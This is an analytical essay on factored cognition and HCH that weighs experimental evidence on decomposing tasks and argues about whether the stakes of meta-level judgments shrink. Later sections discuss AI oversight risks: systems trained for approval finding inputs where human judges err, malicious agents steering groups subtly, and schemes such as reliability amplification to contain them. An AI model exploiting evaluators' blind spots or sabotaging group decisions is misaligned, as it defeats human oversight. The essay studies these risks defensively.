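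Each call to a model covers a single move, and the model sees only what it needs for that move. The system asks for the same move repeatedly until one answer is k votes ahead of every other. It also throws away badly formatted replies, since a model that gets the format wrong may have got the reasoning wrong too. If the correct move turns up with probability p and has only one rival, the chance that it wins the vote is

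pᵏ / (pᵏ + (1 − p)ᵏ).

Suppose p is 0.9 and the winner needs a lead of eight. By this formula, the wrong move wins about once in 43 million votes, so a run of a million moves has about a 98% chance of containing no errors. But if p is 0.4, the correct move wins less than 4% of the time, because voting favours whichever answer the model gives more often.

Meyerson and colleagues say explicitly that they study execution. They assume that somebody has already defined what counts as a step, and they treat how best to split a task automatically as a separate open question. Their result is good evidence that a very long chain of small steps can be reliable, which many people had doubted, but it isn't evidence about whether a tree could have found the steps.

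Pushkin and Abbé (2026), in *LEAD*, show how much the same method's success depends on the puzzle. In Checkers Jumping, two blocks of n pieces swap places along a row by sliding and jumping, which takes (n + 1)² − 1 moves. The prompt contained the best strategy, so the models only had to follow it. With one move per call, OpenAI's o4-mini couldn't get beyond n = 11, a puzzle of just 143 moves.

The model made almost no errors on most moves. On a few hard moves it was wrong more than half the time, and voting selected the wrong move regardless of the number of samples. Each call received only the current position, so there was no way to detect an earlier error in a later call.

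Pushkin and Abbé improved on this by making the steps less isolated. Where the first samples disagree, their system has the model predict eight moves ahead, so that it may notice when a bad move leads to a contradiction. The system then pools the votes from predictions that began at neighbouring positions. With this change, o4-mini could solve puzzles up to n = 13, or 195 moves. (If the first samples all agree, the system accepts the move at once, so a mistake that the model makes every time would still get through.)

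Someone designing a tree for transparency would naturally make each step as small as possible, since small steps are the easiest to check. But in this puzzle, the smallest steps left the model unable to correct itself. Choosing the step size is therefore also a steering decision, which the experimenters made here.

Pushkin and Abbé also let the models choose where to stop. In one condition, a model made as many moves as it estimated it could manage, then restarted from the position it had reached. One move per call generally worked better, but GPT-5.2 did better on the harder puzzles when it chose where to stop. This is the closest these experiments come to comparing a fixed split with one that a model chose, and it is weak evidence that GPT-5.2 chose well. Pushkin and Abbé attribute the gain to restarting at varying positions, which let the model begin at an easy position and carry its momentum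 through a hard one.

The hard moves were largely different for different models, so several models together might cover one another's weak points.

### Experts and developers who knew the answer

The puzzles had a known strategy. For questions about a text, someone has to decide which evidence matters, and in two of Ought's projects people decided this after reading the text themselves.

The first project tested whether people who saw only one step of an argument could judge the whole. In *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time* (Ought, 2020), an expert read a film review by Roger Ebert and wrote a claim about it that was almost certainly true or almost certainly false. She supported the claim with subclaims and quotations, and a second expert added quotations against it. Judges who hadn't read the review then rated single steps, such as whether some quotations supported a subclaim. A claim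 was accepted only if every step passed.

The judges did no better than chance when they saw only the claims. When they also saw subclaims and quotations, the method classified 34 of 49 claims (69%) correctly under the most favourable settings for combining their ratings. It accepted 11 claims, of which 10 were true, but rejected 14 of the 24 true claims. Ought picked these settings after seeing the data, and another plausible choice lowered accuracy to 59%.

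The mistakes are more informative than the accuracy. Under that second choice of settings, nine false claims passed, and in eight cases the judges had overlooked that a key piece of evidence was missing. One false claim was that a film featured a group of high-school activists. The expert defending it quoted the reviewer's references to "rich kids" and "slumming brats", which make the claim look more likely than not. A reader of the whole review would have put the probability below 10%, because one of the activists has finished college and other remarks also suggest that they are adults. The opposing expert could answer only with short quotations, and no short quotation was enough to correct the impression.

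This is the problem of Mara's cupboards in a real experiment. The quotations were genuine and the judges assessed them reasonably, but the judges couldn't see what the expert had left out. The problem was severe here because the expert was deliberately arguing for a falsehood. But the experts also made poor choices when arguing for the truth, even though they had read the whole review. Twelve true claims failed, and the experts' mistakes in writing the claims or choosing the support contributed substantially to eight of those failures.

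In the second project, developers had the correct answers as well. *Iterated Decomposition* (Reppert, Rachbach and colleagues, 2023) describes how a team at Ought wrote programs that split questions about scientific papers into smaller questions for a language model. The developers ran a program on papers for which they knew the answers, read the trace of every call to see where the program went wrong, rewrote that part, and repeated the process.

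One question was how many participants in a medical trial had kept to their treatment. The original program picked the paragraph that looked most relevant and had the model answer from it, which gave the right answer 53% of the time. When the developers supplied the correct passages and left the answering step unchanged, accuracy rose to 77%, so 24 percentage points of the error came from picking the wrong passages.

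In 51 cases the program wrongly reported that the paper didn't mention the matter, each time because it had picked a paragraph that didn't contain the answer. An auditor who checked the replies against those paragraphs would have approved all 51. This is probably the most direct measurement in these experiments of how much the choice of what to ask or read can spoil a result when the other steps are sound. The developers' final program got 70% right.

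Their work on placebos shows how a sensible choice of questions can turn out to be useless. To decide whether a trial had used a placebo, the developers copied their own way of reading a paper. The program listed the groups in the trial, described each, and asked whether any looked like a placebo group. It also asked, paragraph by paragraph, whether there had been a placebo. Accuracy on 48 new trials went from 71% to 98%. But the traces showed that nearly all the improvement came from the paragraphs. The questions about groups kept ending in uncertainty, because the model kept deciding that participants might have guessed which group they were in. (A simple search for words such as "placebo" and "open-label" reached 94%, though it was hopeless at describing the placebo, where the program improved from 25% to 65%.)

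The developers could discover this only because they knew the right answers. Reppert and colleagues say they always had these answers, and they hope models will eventually do the repairs. An unsolved problem would have no known answers to compare with. A reader of the trace would see thoughtful questions about trial groups and have no particular reason to doubt them. The model was much weaker than current ones, which would probably find the right paragraph more often.

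### When the players had to steer

Ought did run one experiment in which no one imposed a tree of questions on the participants. From September to November 2018, it had programmers work on problems in relay, using an app it had built to see which strategies people would come up with under those conditions. Goldhaber and Evans describe the results in *Solving math problems by relay*. Each player had ten minutes to work on a mathematical programming problem, with a shared document for notes and another window for code, before the next player took over the notes and code. The problems came from Project Euler, a website that automatically checks answers, and one of these programmers would have needed between 20 and 90 minutes to solve one alone.

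A total of 103 programmers volunteered. They started 40 problems and solved four.

How bad this is depends on how long the players tried. Together they worked for 48 hours, an average of 72 minutes, or about seven turns, per problem. Most relays therefore ended after roughly as much work as one person would have needed, and even a fairly good method might have failed in that time. But on one problem, 41 players who had ten minutes each, or nearly seven hours in total, failed to find the single wrong line of code.

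A player who commented on the write-up sometimes inherited a ten-page document that recorded everything people had tried but gave no clear next step, and reading it took up the whole turn. The player made the most progress when a predecessor had left a task that someone could do without understanding the rest, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers. In other words, the relay worked when an earlier player had steered well and written down the result. Some players noticed this and, although nobody had told them to, spent their turns tidying the notes and listing next steps. In at least one document, they also wrote out the strategy for others to follow. This is weak evidence that participants can work out for themselves that steering needs attention, but not that they steer well.

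Wentworth thought the relay confirmed a broader criticism. He compares HCH to an infinite bureaucracy and thinks it would fail for the reasons real ones do. He says most bureaucrats are decent people who honestly try to help, but coordinating them is still difficult. A participant had told him that the relay's documents were mostly useless and that people kept repeating one another's work until someone, usually the same person, ignored the notes and solved the problem alone in a single turn.

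The write-up supports this only in part. Players did get lost in long documents, but in three attempts at one problem they quickly built on each other's work and reached the right answer. Goldhaber and Evans also decline to draw Wentworth's conclusion. They point out that the players were inexperienced and that nobody rigorously compared them with people working alone. Goldhaber added in the comments that the problems, the teams or the software might have been to blame.

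Rohin Shah replied that he had expected the relay to go badly and still had hopes for factored cognition. Before anyone had played, he predicted that one hard problem would take more than 50 times as long by relay as it would take him alone, or more than 1,500 players. For a 45-minute problem, he thought it plausible that the fifth player would ignore the first four and work out the answer. He thinks a tree of AI systems would have an advantage over the players, because designers could work out an elaborate way of cooperating once and every copy of the model could use it, whereas each new human has to learn it. Wentworth accepted this point, but said that if so much depended on it, testing it on people should be a high priority.

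Wei Dai questioned whether bureaucracies are a fair comparison. He argued that, in economic theory, most of the waste in organisations arises because people want different things, and copies of one person would want the same thing. Wentworth answered that he had worked at start-ups with about 20 people who largely shared a goal, and they still had coordination problems.

One of Wentworth's examples suggests why shared goals might not be enough. A business owner who knows no law and a lawyer who doesn't know the business write a contract together. Wentworth expects it to be worse than one written by an owner who is also a lawyer, however much both want it to be good. The owner can't tell which facts about her business matter legally, and the lawyer can't ask about facts he has no reason to suspect. This explanation is inferred from the example, and Wentworth doesn't state it. Each may answer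 every question correctly, and the contract may still lack a clause she needs.

### What would count as a success?

Harth doubts that a tree can find good questions for hard problems, and he offered a prediction to test this. He gave an 85% chance that Ought, using a structure like strong HCH, would fail to show anything roughly equivalent to solving the hardest exercise in a textbook if each participant was new to the subject and had at most 30 minutes. Before he wrote his posts on factored cognition, he would have put the chance of failure at between 50% and 60%. He added that a success would prove him wrong and be very good news.

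None of the experiments described here attempts it. The relay is the most similar, but its players were programmers working on programming problems, all of them could see the original problem, and they worked in a line instead of a tree.

Shah didn't expect a small number of people to pass Harth's test either, at least without tricks such as automating parts of the decomposition or storing strategies for reuse. But he thought Ought had chosen tasks where success would support an argument for safety, and that failure would be only weak evidence that factored cognition can't work.

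This makes a success more informative than a failure. If a tree of strangers solved the exercise, someone in it must have found useful questions without knowing the subject, which Harth doubts people can do. If the tree failed, supporters could reasonably say that it was too small or that the participants needed more practice. That defence is fair for any single experiment, but it means the case for good steering has to rest on successes, and experiments with people have produced hardly any.

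### Models that choose their own questions

The best success so far comes from mathematics. In Hilbert, the theorem-proving system discussed earlier, a language model proposes the subgoals, and its guidance helped one prover more than thousands of extra attempts did. This is strong evidence that a system can choose good subgoals, at least when Lean can check each split. The model learned to propose subgoals from its earlier training, not from a series of meta-questions, so the choice of subgoals ultimately rested on a learned prior that happened to work well for competition mathematics.

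Other researchers have given models this choice in areas where no such checker exists. In *Recursive Language Models* (2025), Zhang, Kraska and Khattab let a model decide how to split its own input. Someone still gives the model the text and a question about it, so its task is more like finding the right paragraph in a medical paper than deciding what to investigate.

Research agents have more freedom, because they decide which experiments to run and when the results are good enough. In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), OpenAI announced that it had built an automated "research intern" that carries out well-defined tasks under human direction, and noted that people still set the priorities. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 research questions from two unpublished papers. The agents did all the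 engineering themselves, but the papers' original authors rejected both results.

Two cases are too few to establish much, and we can't tell from a rejection alone whether the agents asked poor questions or handled good ones badly. One way to find out would be to give the same agents a list of subquestions from the original authors and have them try again. If the authors accepted the new results, the agents' engineering was already good enough and their choice of questions was at fault.

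## Do the stakes shrink at each higher level?

The choice of questions can decide whether a tree succeeds, but the last judgment in a series of meta-questions may still matter very little. Ana's first question affects which present she buys. Chloe's rule affects only how Ben picks that question, and one more adviser would have affected only how Chloe picked her rule. A mistake further up has to pass through more people before it reaches Mara, and any of them might notice it or might have done the same thing without the bad advice. One could argue that after a few steps, so little is at stake that leaving the judgment to a hunch does almost no harm (the diminishing-stakes reply).

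Nobody seems to have published this argument about HCH or factored cognition, so this version is a reconstruction. The closest thing is a discussion under *Embedded self-justification, or something like that*, an essay by the blogger nostalgebraist. The essay describes an agent that keeps improving its own decision-making methods. Eventually the agent runs out of resources and has to rely on a method it has never compared with any other. nostalgebraist calls this method the agent's boundary and says the agent trusts it least.

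One commenter pointed out that engineers already accept such boundaries. Before training a model, they choose its hyperparameters, settings such as the learning rate. They can use a search program to find good ones, but the program has settings of its own, and hardly anyone tunes those. The commenter's explanation was that each further level of tuning improves the model less and multiplies the computation. But the commenter conceded that the diminishing improvement "can't actually be proved" and that people believe in it from experience.

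Another commenter divided the boundary into a ceiling, the top level that directs everything else, and a floor, the basic operations that make up everything else. Changing the ceiling seemed "relatively safe" to this commenter, and changing the floor relatively dangerous. That supports the reply if the judgment at the end of the meta-questions belongs only to the ceiling. Chloe's hunch is at the top of its series, but it is also the kind of quick mental operation that every participant uses all the time. A third commenter noticed the same overlap on introspection and said that in humans the ceiling and floor seem "all mixed together".

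### When is another level worth the effort?

Research on how people should spend limited thinking time offers a measure that makes the reply more precise. *Monitor-Generate-Verify (MGV)* (Oh and Gobet, 2025) reviews this research and defines the value of a computation as the improvement it is expected to bring to a decision, minus a penalty for the thinking it takes. When every further computation has negative value, a person should stop thinking and act.

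The same comparison works for a series of meta-questions. Level 0 is the choice of a question, level 1 is the choice of a rule for picking questions, level 2 is the choice of a way to pick rules, and so on. Let L be the largest loss that a bad choice at level 0 can cause, and suppose that each level puts at stake a fraction r of what the level below it does. Level k then has rᵏL at stake. The table shows the results if L is 100.

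| Level | At stake if r = 0.5 | At stake if r = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 50 | 90 |
| 2 | 25 | 81 |
| 3 | 12.5 | 73 |
| 4 | 6.3 | 66 |
| 5 | 3.1 | 59 |

Suppose also that thinking carefully about any one level takes effort worth 5. With r = 0.5, level 4 may still be worth thinking about, but level 5 isn't, because the effort would outweigh the gain even if it were certain to turn the worst choice into the best one.

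Raising L adds few levels. If a bad choice could lose 100 million instead of 100, the stakes would take only 20 more levels to fall below 5. However large L is, there is a level at which the remaining judgment is worth less than one more round of thinking about it.

This is the strongest form of the reply because it doesn't require Chloe's hunch to be right. If it holds, even someone who had carefully examined every level so far would now stop and rely on a hunch. That would help with a problem that philosophers discuss outside AI. People always stop at some finite point when they decide how to decide, and according to Lin's *On the regress problem of deciding how to decide*, the difficulty is to explain what would make stopping rational. Shrinking stakes would be one explanation, though Lin offers his own.

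With r = 0.9, the stakes don't fall below 5 until level 29. Thinking about levels 1 to 28 would cost 140 in total, which is more than a bad choice could have cost. Nobody should do that, so thinking about a level can be a waste even when the stakes there are larger than the cost. The stakes are the most that thinking could gain, and it will usually gain less. If the stakes are smaller than the cost, the thinking is a waste.

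### What would make the stakes shrink?

One reason for r to be below 1 is that different rules often give the same advice. Suppose that two rules for choosing a first question disagree in half of all cases. Switching from one to the other then changes the question only half the time, so on average the choice of rule has at most half as much at stake as the choice of question. If this holds independently at every level, a change at level 5 gets all the way down to the question once in 32 times. That is where the figure of 3.1 comes from. It is an average, and when the change does get through, the loss can be the full 100. (Whether a small average is good enough for safety is another matter, especially if one rule guides many trees or somebody is trying to exploit it.)

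If everyone lists the options at every level in advance, r can't be more than 1. A rule can only lead to one of the questions on the list, so choosing the worst rule can't be worse than choosing the worst question. But r doesn't have to be less than 1. If Chloe's rule and the alternative she might have sent lead to the best and worst questions on Ana's list, as much depends on the choice of rule as on the choice of question. The same could be true one level up, if one way of picking rules leads to Chloe's rule and another leads to the alternative. If each choice determines the one below it in this way, the series can go on forever without the stakes shrinking.

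The reply also depends on the people lower down catching bad advice. If Chloe had told Ben to choose the first question in alphabetical order, he would probably have ignored her. But people tend to ask a meta-question when they have no strong opinion of their own, and people who already have good reasons for their choice of question are much better able to resist bad advice. Ana and Ben had no strong opinion, so they had little reason to overrule the answers they got.

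### Ordering checks and looking for a cause

The stakes do shrink quickly in some ordinary work. Suppose a reviewer has 100 studies of iron supplements and three checks to apply to each. One check rejects half of all studies, another 30%, and the third 10%, independently of one another. She discards a study as soon as it fails a check. She makes 185 checks on average in the best order, which begins with the strictest check, and 253 in the worst. She keeps the same studies either way, so a bad choice of order adds at most 68 checks on average.

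She could choose the order by trying all three checks on a few studies first, or by asking a colleague who has done similar reviews. Both methods will probably put the most lenient check last. If they disagree only about which of the stricter two comes first, the choice of method has 20 checks at stake, so r is about 0.3. At that rate, the next level up would have only about six checks at stake, and she could do those in less time than it would take to think about how to choose a method. The stakes shrink because every method has to work with the same three checks and any sensible method gets most of the order right.

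Suppose instead that workers in an office keep getting headaches, and the company gives a team ten days to find out why. The team has ten tests of the air that each take a day. If the cause is in the air, running them in a bad order delays the answer by at most nine days. But the team also had to decide to test the air. If flickering lamps are causing the headaches, no order of air tests will find the cause, and the workers may have headaches for another year. The choice of field then has about 40 times as much at stake as the choice of order, so r is about 40 at this step.

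Going up another level doesn't reduce the stakes. The manager who set up the team asked whom to consult. A ventilation engineer would have tested the air and a lighting engineer would have tested the lamps, so choosing the engineer meant choosing the field, and r is 1 at that step.

Feedback can lower these stakes. If the team has 20 days and all the air tests come back clean, it can move on to the lamps. Starting with the wrong field then delays the team by ten days instead of a year, and r falls from about 40 to just over 1. This works only if the team can tell that it has failed. If one of the tests turns up a dusty filter, the team may replace the filter, wrongly report that it has found the cause, and stop testing.

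### When a higher level adds options

The choice of field had more at stake than the order of tests because it added tests that weren't on the original list. In the talk Ought published, Stuhlmüller says "the object-level approach can change radically" as the budget for a meta-question grows. He thinks the same applies one level up, to the way people look for approaches.

Stuhlmüller was explaining why users should go meta, not estimating how much is at stake at each level, and his remarks are compatible with stakes that eventually shrink. But they make it harder to combine the diminishing-stakes reply with the case for meta-questions, because if a good answer to a meta-question can change the whole approach, a bad one can prevent the tree from reaching an approach that works.

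A defender could try to save the limit on r by defining L more broadly, as the difference between the best and worst results that anyone could reach with any option, including options that nobody has thought of yet. No level can then have more than L at stake. The stakes may still rise for a while as people look beyond the first list, and the new definition doesn't make them fall. It also makes L very hard to estimate, because L now depends on options that nobody has listed.

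Economists met the same regress when modeling people who think imperfectly. If someone chooses her actions imperfectly because thinking takes effort, it seems odd to assume that she chooses her way of thinking perfectly. In an example from *How to Decide How to Decide How to* (Lipman 1991), a person can take either $100 or a second amount, which is nothing if a given 500-digit number is prime and $200 if it isn't. She has all the information she needs, but she doesn't know which amount is larger. She could guess or try to work it out. If she isn't sure how hard the calculation would be, she could first buy a book of algorithms, but she would have to decide whether the book is worth buying.

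At each level, Lipman adds the new ways of thinking that have become available and whatever the person doesn't know about them. He asks whether the list of options is ever complete, meaning that it already includes every way of reducing her uncertainty about the options. In general, no finite level is enough. Even a list that combines all the finite levels leaves out some options, such as a procedure that does one calculation from the first level, then one from the second, and so on without end. But he proves that the list eventually stops growing if the modeller keeps extending it beyond the finite levels. One can then assume without contradiction that the person picks whatever looks best to her from the complete list.

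That is a solution to the economists' problem, because it means that a model of imperfect thinkers can be consistent. It doesn't show that the stakes shrink. The proof requires almost nothing of how much the options are worth, only that adding new ones doesn't change how the person sees the old ones. It therefore works just as well if the new options at every level are far better than all the earlier ones. (This is an inference from Lipman's assumptions, since he doesn't discuss shrinking stakes.)

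Lipman's model also ends much like Ana's tree. The person chooses from the complete list of procedures according to what Lipman calls her "primitive, gut-level view" of the situation, which he says may be seriously flawed. No procedure on the list can resolve the uncertainty about itself.

A 2021 paper by the philosopher Philip Trammell, *Fixed-point solutions to the regress problem in normative uncertainty*, comes closer to supporting the reply. Trammell considers someone who doesn't know which theory of rational decision is correct, or which theory to use for choosing between those theories, and so on upwards. He identifies circumstances in which this regress isn't a problem because the hierarchy settles on an answer. In those circumstances, the levels beyond some point hardly change the verdict. But his example starts with a given set of acts to choose from, as the reviewer starts with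 her three checks. Someone in the office team's position may not yet know which acts to compare.

### Little to gain and much already decided

There is good evidence that thinking longer often gains little. Lin, Zeng and colleagues (2026) found in *Plan and Budget* that many language models overthink, producing long, rambling reasoning even for simple questions. *Better than logarithmic returns to reasoning* considers how much a plan improves with thinking time if the planner can't gather new information. A plan made in one second might be weak, one made in five minutes reasonable, and one made in a day better, but after a year, more thinking would add almost nothing.

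If returns to thinking time were logarithmic, multiplying that time by a given factor would always bring the same improvement. Going from a second to five minutes, from five minutes to a day, and from a day to a year each multiply the time by roughly 300, so each step would help about equally. The intuition in the essay is that the last step helps much less, which would make the returns to pure thought even worse than logarithmic.

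The marginal gain from thinking longer about a judgment is how much better the result would be. The judgment's total influence is how much the result depends on it, whether or not anyone thinks about it further. If the influence is small, the gain must be small too, and the diminishing-stakes reply relies on this inference. But the gain can also be small when the influence is enormous, so a small gain doesn't show that the judgment hardly matters.

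The bet on the 500-digit number shows that someone's estimate of what more thinking is worth can be far smaller than the amount that depends on the assumption behind the estimate. The figures here are a reconstruction. Only about one in 1,150 numbers of that length is prime, so someone who knows this and assumes the number is random will choose the second amount without calculating. She expects to be wrong once in 1,150 times, at a loss of $100, so a perfect calculation is worth about nine cents to her, and she is right not to buy the book. But if the person who set up the bet deliberately chose a prime, she will get nothing when she could have had $100.

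Chloe's position is similar. If she had thought about her rule for another hour, she would probably have kept it, because she knew nothing about Mara and couldn't find out about a fire or cold hands. More thinking would have gained her almost nothing, but her rule still determined what Ana asked first, and so probably which present Mara got.

Language models provide some evidence of the same pattern. Oh and Gobet cite a finding by Luo and colleagues (2025) that models commit early to a line of reasoning and seldom recover if it is a poor one. A poor start reduced performance by nearly 20%, and checking and refining the answer afterwards rarely helped. The early choice had already lowered performance, so the small benefit of later checking doesn't show that the models had nothing important to decide. The finding concerns the choice of an initial strategy, not a judgment several levels up,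 and newer models may recover more often. Oh and Gobet propose that a system should assess the task before it starts generating an answer, but they haven't tested this.

We can also underestimate a judgment by looking only at its immediate effect. Some of the research that Oh and Gobet review treats planning as a sequence, in which the value of one piece of thinking includes the further thinking it makes possible. For the office team, the idea of looking at the lamps is valuable only because of the tests the team can then run.

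People can also stop while a lot is still at stake because the next level takes too much work. The commenter on nostalgebraist's essay observed that a program that compares several methods has to run all of them, so each level multiplies the work. Suppose we measure effort in the same units as L, and thinking about level 1 takes 5, level 2 takes 50, and level 3 takes 500. With L = 100, nobody should think about level 3, even if r is 1 and the full 100 is still at stake there. Stopping is as sensible here as it was when r was 0.5, but the hunch that follows can still be responsible for most of the result.

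### Who decides that r is small?

The diminishing-stakes reply requires someone to estimate r, and that estimate may also be unchecked. If Chloe had stopped because she thought little depended on her answer, her tree would have contained a second hunch, about how much the first one mattered. She could have asked someone else to estimate r, but then she would have needed to know how much depended on choosing a good estimator.

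Switching to a simple rule doesn't necessarily avoid this, because a person with several rules still has to pick one. Psychologists who favour quick rules of thumb have argued that anyone who looks for the ideal amount of thinking faces an infinite regress, since she has to decide how much information to consider when deciding. Feeney (2001), in *Simple heuristics*, replies that in certain cases the rules of thumb themselves lead to an endless series of decisions about how best to decide.

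Developers of AI agents currently tend to decide in advance when an agent should think more. According to *How should LLM agents spend their test time compute*, most agents follow hand-written rules such as "always plan" or "never plan". Each rule amounts to a rough estimate of how much planning matters, but other people can at least read it and object before the agent runs.

An unchecked estimate of r can be inaccurate without causing a serious problem. Suppose someone believes r is 0.5 and stops at level 5, thinking that about 3 is at stake. If r is really 0.6, she has left about 8 to a hunch, which is still a small amount. If r is really 0.9, she has left 59. The error compounds over the levels, so a mistake about r does much more harm when the true value is close to 1 than when it is well below 1.

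People can also make the worse mistake of assuming that r is the same at every level. Suppose the stakes fall from 100 to 50, 25, 12.5 and about 6 over the first four steps. A careful person might expect about 3 at the next level and stop. But if somebody could have suggested a new field at that level, and its r is 20, the stakes there are 125, which is more than the original 100. The person could not have predicted this from the lower levels.

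nostalgebraist's essay has a parable about this. An agent spends a lot of its resources on one calculation. It takes some of them away to look for a faster method and almost immediately finds one that reduces the number of steps from Nⁿ to Nⁿ⁻¹. If N is 1,000, that makes the calculation a thousand times faster. The agent then looks for a better way of deciding when to do such research, and that pays off too. After several more levels, it has spent so long thinking about thinking that a slow-witted predator eats it. At each stage, nostalgebraist asks whether the agent could have anticipated the result. An agent that assumed r was small would have escaped the predator but missed the faster method. The parable is invented, so it can't tell us how often either thing happens.

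Where people have solved similar problems before, they can measure r instead of guessing. They could take 100 finished trees, replace the advice at one level with a different adviser's, rerun everything below it, and see how much better or worse the final answers get. Oh and Gobet describe a training method by De Sabbata and colleagues (2024) that measures the value of thinking in a comparable way. It rewards a language model for how much its reasoning raises the logarithm of the probability it assigns to the correct answer, and subtracts a penalty for each token. For example, reasoning that raises the probability from 50% to 80% adds about 0.47 to the reward before the penalty. At a penalty of 0.001 per token, that reasoning is worthwhile if it takes 300 tokens but not 600. Models trained this way learned to reason briefly about easy questions and at length about hard ones.

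That method needs known answers, as did the repairs that Ought's developers made to their programs. Results from solved problems may carry over to an unsolved problem of the same kind, but somebody has to judge whether the kinds match.

Still, it can be easier to judge how much a choice matters than to make it well. The reviewer doesn't know the best order for her three checks, but she can be sure that a bad order won't add more than two checks per study. For her, the diminishing-stakes reply replaces a hard question with an easy one, whose answer she can safely leave unchecked. The office team has no such limit. It can work out how much the order of the air tests matters, but it can't estimate how much overlooking the lamps matters until somebody thinks of them.

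## Are small average stakes enough for safety?

Suppose the designers of a tree have measured r on many solved problems and found it to be 0.5 at every level. If the choice of a question has 100 at stake, a judgment five levels up has only about 3 at stake, and thinking carefully about it would take effort worth 5. According to the diminishing-stakes reply, the designers can leave that judgment to a hunch or a default rule.

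Small average stakes are probably enough for safety when one tree runs under ordinary conditions. But 3 is an average for a single use of the judgment, on the kinds of problem the designers happened to test. It doesn't measure how much harm could result if thousands of trees rely on the same judgment, if the people who should catch a mistake would make it too, or if somebody looks for cases where the judgment fails.

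### One rule at a thousand nodes

Chloe's hunch guided a single tree. If the designers like her rule and put it in the manual, people may apply it at 1,000 nodes, with 3 at stake at each. If the losses add, the rule has 3,000 at stake in total, and it would be foolish not to spend 5 on examining it. (The calculations about reuse and shared errors are reconstructions.)

Losses add up when the nodes belong to separate trees, each with its own task, such as buying a present or allocating a kidney. But if all 1,000 nodes belong to one tree whose answer is worth 100, the total loss can't exceed 100, however many nodes go wrong.

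Reuse also makes the losses come all at once. Suppose 1,000 participants each follow a different hunch, and each hunch independently has a 10% chance of being bad and causing a loss of 3. The expected loss is 300, and the actual loss will almost always be between 200 and 400. If they all follow one rule that has a 10% chance of being bad, the expected loss is still 300, but they have a 90% chance of losing nothing and a 10% chance of losing 3,000. This difference should matter a great deal to an organisation that could survive losing 400 but not 3,000.

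However, one rule is much easier to examine than 1,000 hunches. If r is 0.5, multiplying the stakes by 1,000 makes about ten more levels worth thinking about, provided that the trees also share those levels. Reuse is therefore a reason to examine more levels before stopping. The diminishing-stakes reply can accommodate this if the stakes are added up across all the trees that use the rule.

### Three checks with one blind spot

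Designers might accept that some judgments will be bad and rely on other people to catch the mistakes. If three people check Ana's plan independently, and each misses a given fault 10% of the time, all three miss it only 0.1% of the time. But if the same person checks the plan three times, and misses 10% of faults because she has a blind spot, the second and third checks catch nothing new and 10% of faults still get through. Three copies of one model have the same problem because they share the same blind spots.

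Most groups of checkers fall somewhere in between, and even a small shared blind spot lets many more faults get past all of them. Suppose each of the three checkers still misses 10% of faults, but 2% of all faults are ones that none of them can see, and their other misses are independent. All three then miss about 2.05% of faults, roughly 20 times as many as if they were fully independent. Adding more checkers with the same blind spot could not bring the figure below 2%.

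Voting has the same weakness. By Condorcet's jury theorem, a majority is more likely to be right than any one voter under the conditions listed in *Epistemic Filtering and Collective Hallucination* (2026): the voters are equally competent, decide independently, choose between two options, and are each more likely to be right than wrong. HCH has Hugh at every node, so it fails the independence condition about as badly as possible. Gradient Institute's *scaling sameness* points out that such failures are hard to spot, because observers become more confident when they see similar models agree, even if the models are all making the same mistake.

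The problem extends beyond copies of one model. Dung and Mai, in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, ask whether different alignment techniques fail independently or together. Developers increasingly combine imperfect techniques in the hope that one will work where another fails, but this gives little protection if the techniques all fail under the same conditions.

### Someone who looks for the bad cases

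Suppose a steering rule gives terrible advice in one case out of a million. A thousand ordinary users will probably never come across such a case. But somebody who wants the rule to fail needs only one, and if they can try ten million cases on a copy of the system, they will find about ten.

An attacker may not even have to search. If a company that sells baking equipment knew that thousands of trees begin by asking about hobbies, it could give away sourdough starter so that many people's messages mentioned bread. The trees would then recommend proving baskets more often, even though every sub-answer would be true.

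The search can also happen without an adversary. Christiano argues that if developers train a system hard enough for human approval, it will probably find the inputs on which people judge unreasonably. A model that learns to imitate people also has their weak spots.

A small average r is no longer reassuring when someone or something selects the cases. In the earlier example, a change of judgment at level 5 affected Ana's question only one time in 32. An attacker who can choose the cases will choose the one where it does, which puts the full 100 at stake.

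### Agents that fail by chance

Christiano answers by treating chance failures and attacks as separate problems. He calls an agent corrigible if it honestly tries to help and to let people notice and correct its mistakes. Reliability amplification combines agents that are occasionally incorrigible by chance into a group that is incorrigible less often.

Amplification makes failures more common, so it needs to be paired with a way to make a group more reliable than its members. If a decision depends on ten people, each has a 1% chance of sabotaging it, and one saboteur is enough, the decision goes wrong almost 10% of the time. After a few more rounds of amplification, failure is nearly certain. Christiano imagines that one day in a million he has an irresistible urge to watch the world burn. He would like to combine copies of himself into a group that gives in to that urge only one day in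 a billion.

In the method he proposed in 2016, three agents discuss a decision and each suggests an action. Each agent then votes for all the suggestions it approves of, and the system picks at random among those with the most votes. Suppose each agent has a 1% chance of being malicious. The method fails if two or more are malicious, which happens about 0.03% of the time. Exactly one is malicious about 3% of the time. If the two honest agents can't tell good suggestions from bad ones, the system picks the malicious suggestion in a third of those cases, and the overall failure rate is about 1%, the same as for a single agent. If they can always tell, the failure rate falls to 0.03%.

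This is harder than redundancy in computers, where a machine repeats a calculation three times and takes the majority result. That works because the calculation has one right answer. Christiano gives the example of a decision with 99 good answers and one bad one, where each agent picks an answer at random. If the agents with good answers can't agree on one of them, they may be unable to outvote the bad one, and the failure rate stays at 1%. Choosing a subquestion is often like this. If one honest adviser suggests asking about hobbies and another suggests complaints, a malicious third suggestion ties with each of them at one vote.

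A series of choices is even harder, because each adviser's question may be only the first step of a plan she has in mind. Once the group adopts her question, it depends on her to know what comes next. Christiano proposes that the advisers work out a shared plan that any of them could continue. He adds that they need similar abilities, since one who is much cleverer than the others could steer them towards subtly bad choices, and that arguing with each other leaves them less time to think.

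The method therefore costs some capability, and Christiano gives a condition for when it is worth it. Say a round of capability amplification adds Δ′ to the system's capability but multiplies its failure rate by R′, while a round of reliability amplification divides the failure rate by R but takes away Δ. Alternating between them makes progress on both if

Δ′ / log R′ > Δ / log R.

For example, if R′ is 10 and R is 100, one round of reliability amplification makes up for two rounds of capability amplification, so it must reduce capability by less than the two rounds increase it. Christiano thought this condition was plausible but far from certain.

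*Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* describes a newer way to combine models when an adversary may control fewer than half of them. Its guarantees about how safe the output is and how often the system declines to give one depend only on how much the good models' outputs overlap. If good advisers favour different first questions, their outputs presumably overlap very little, so such a system might often decline to choose a question. It also needs a supply of good models, which the talk leaves to other research.

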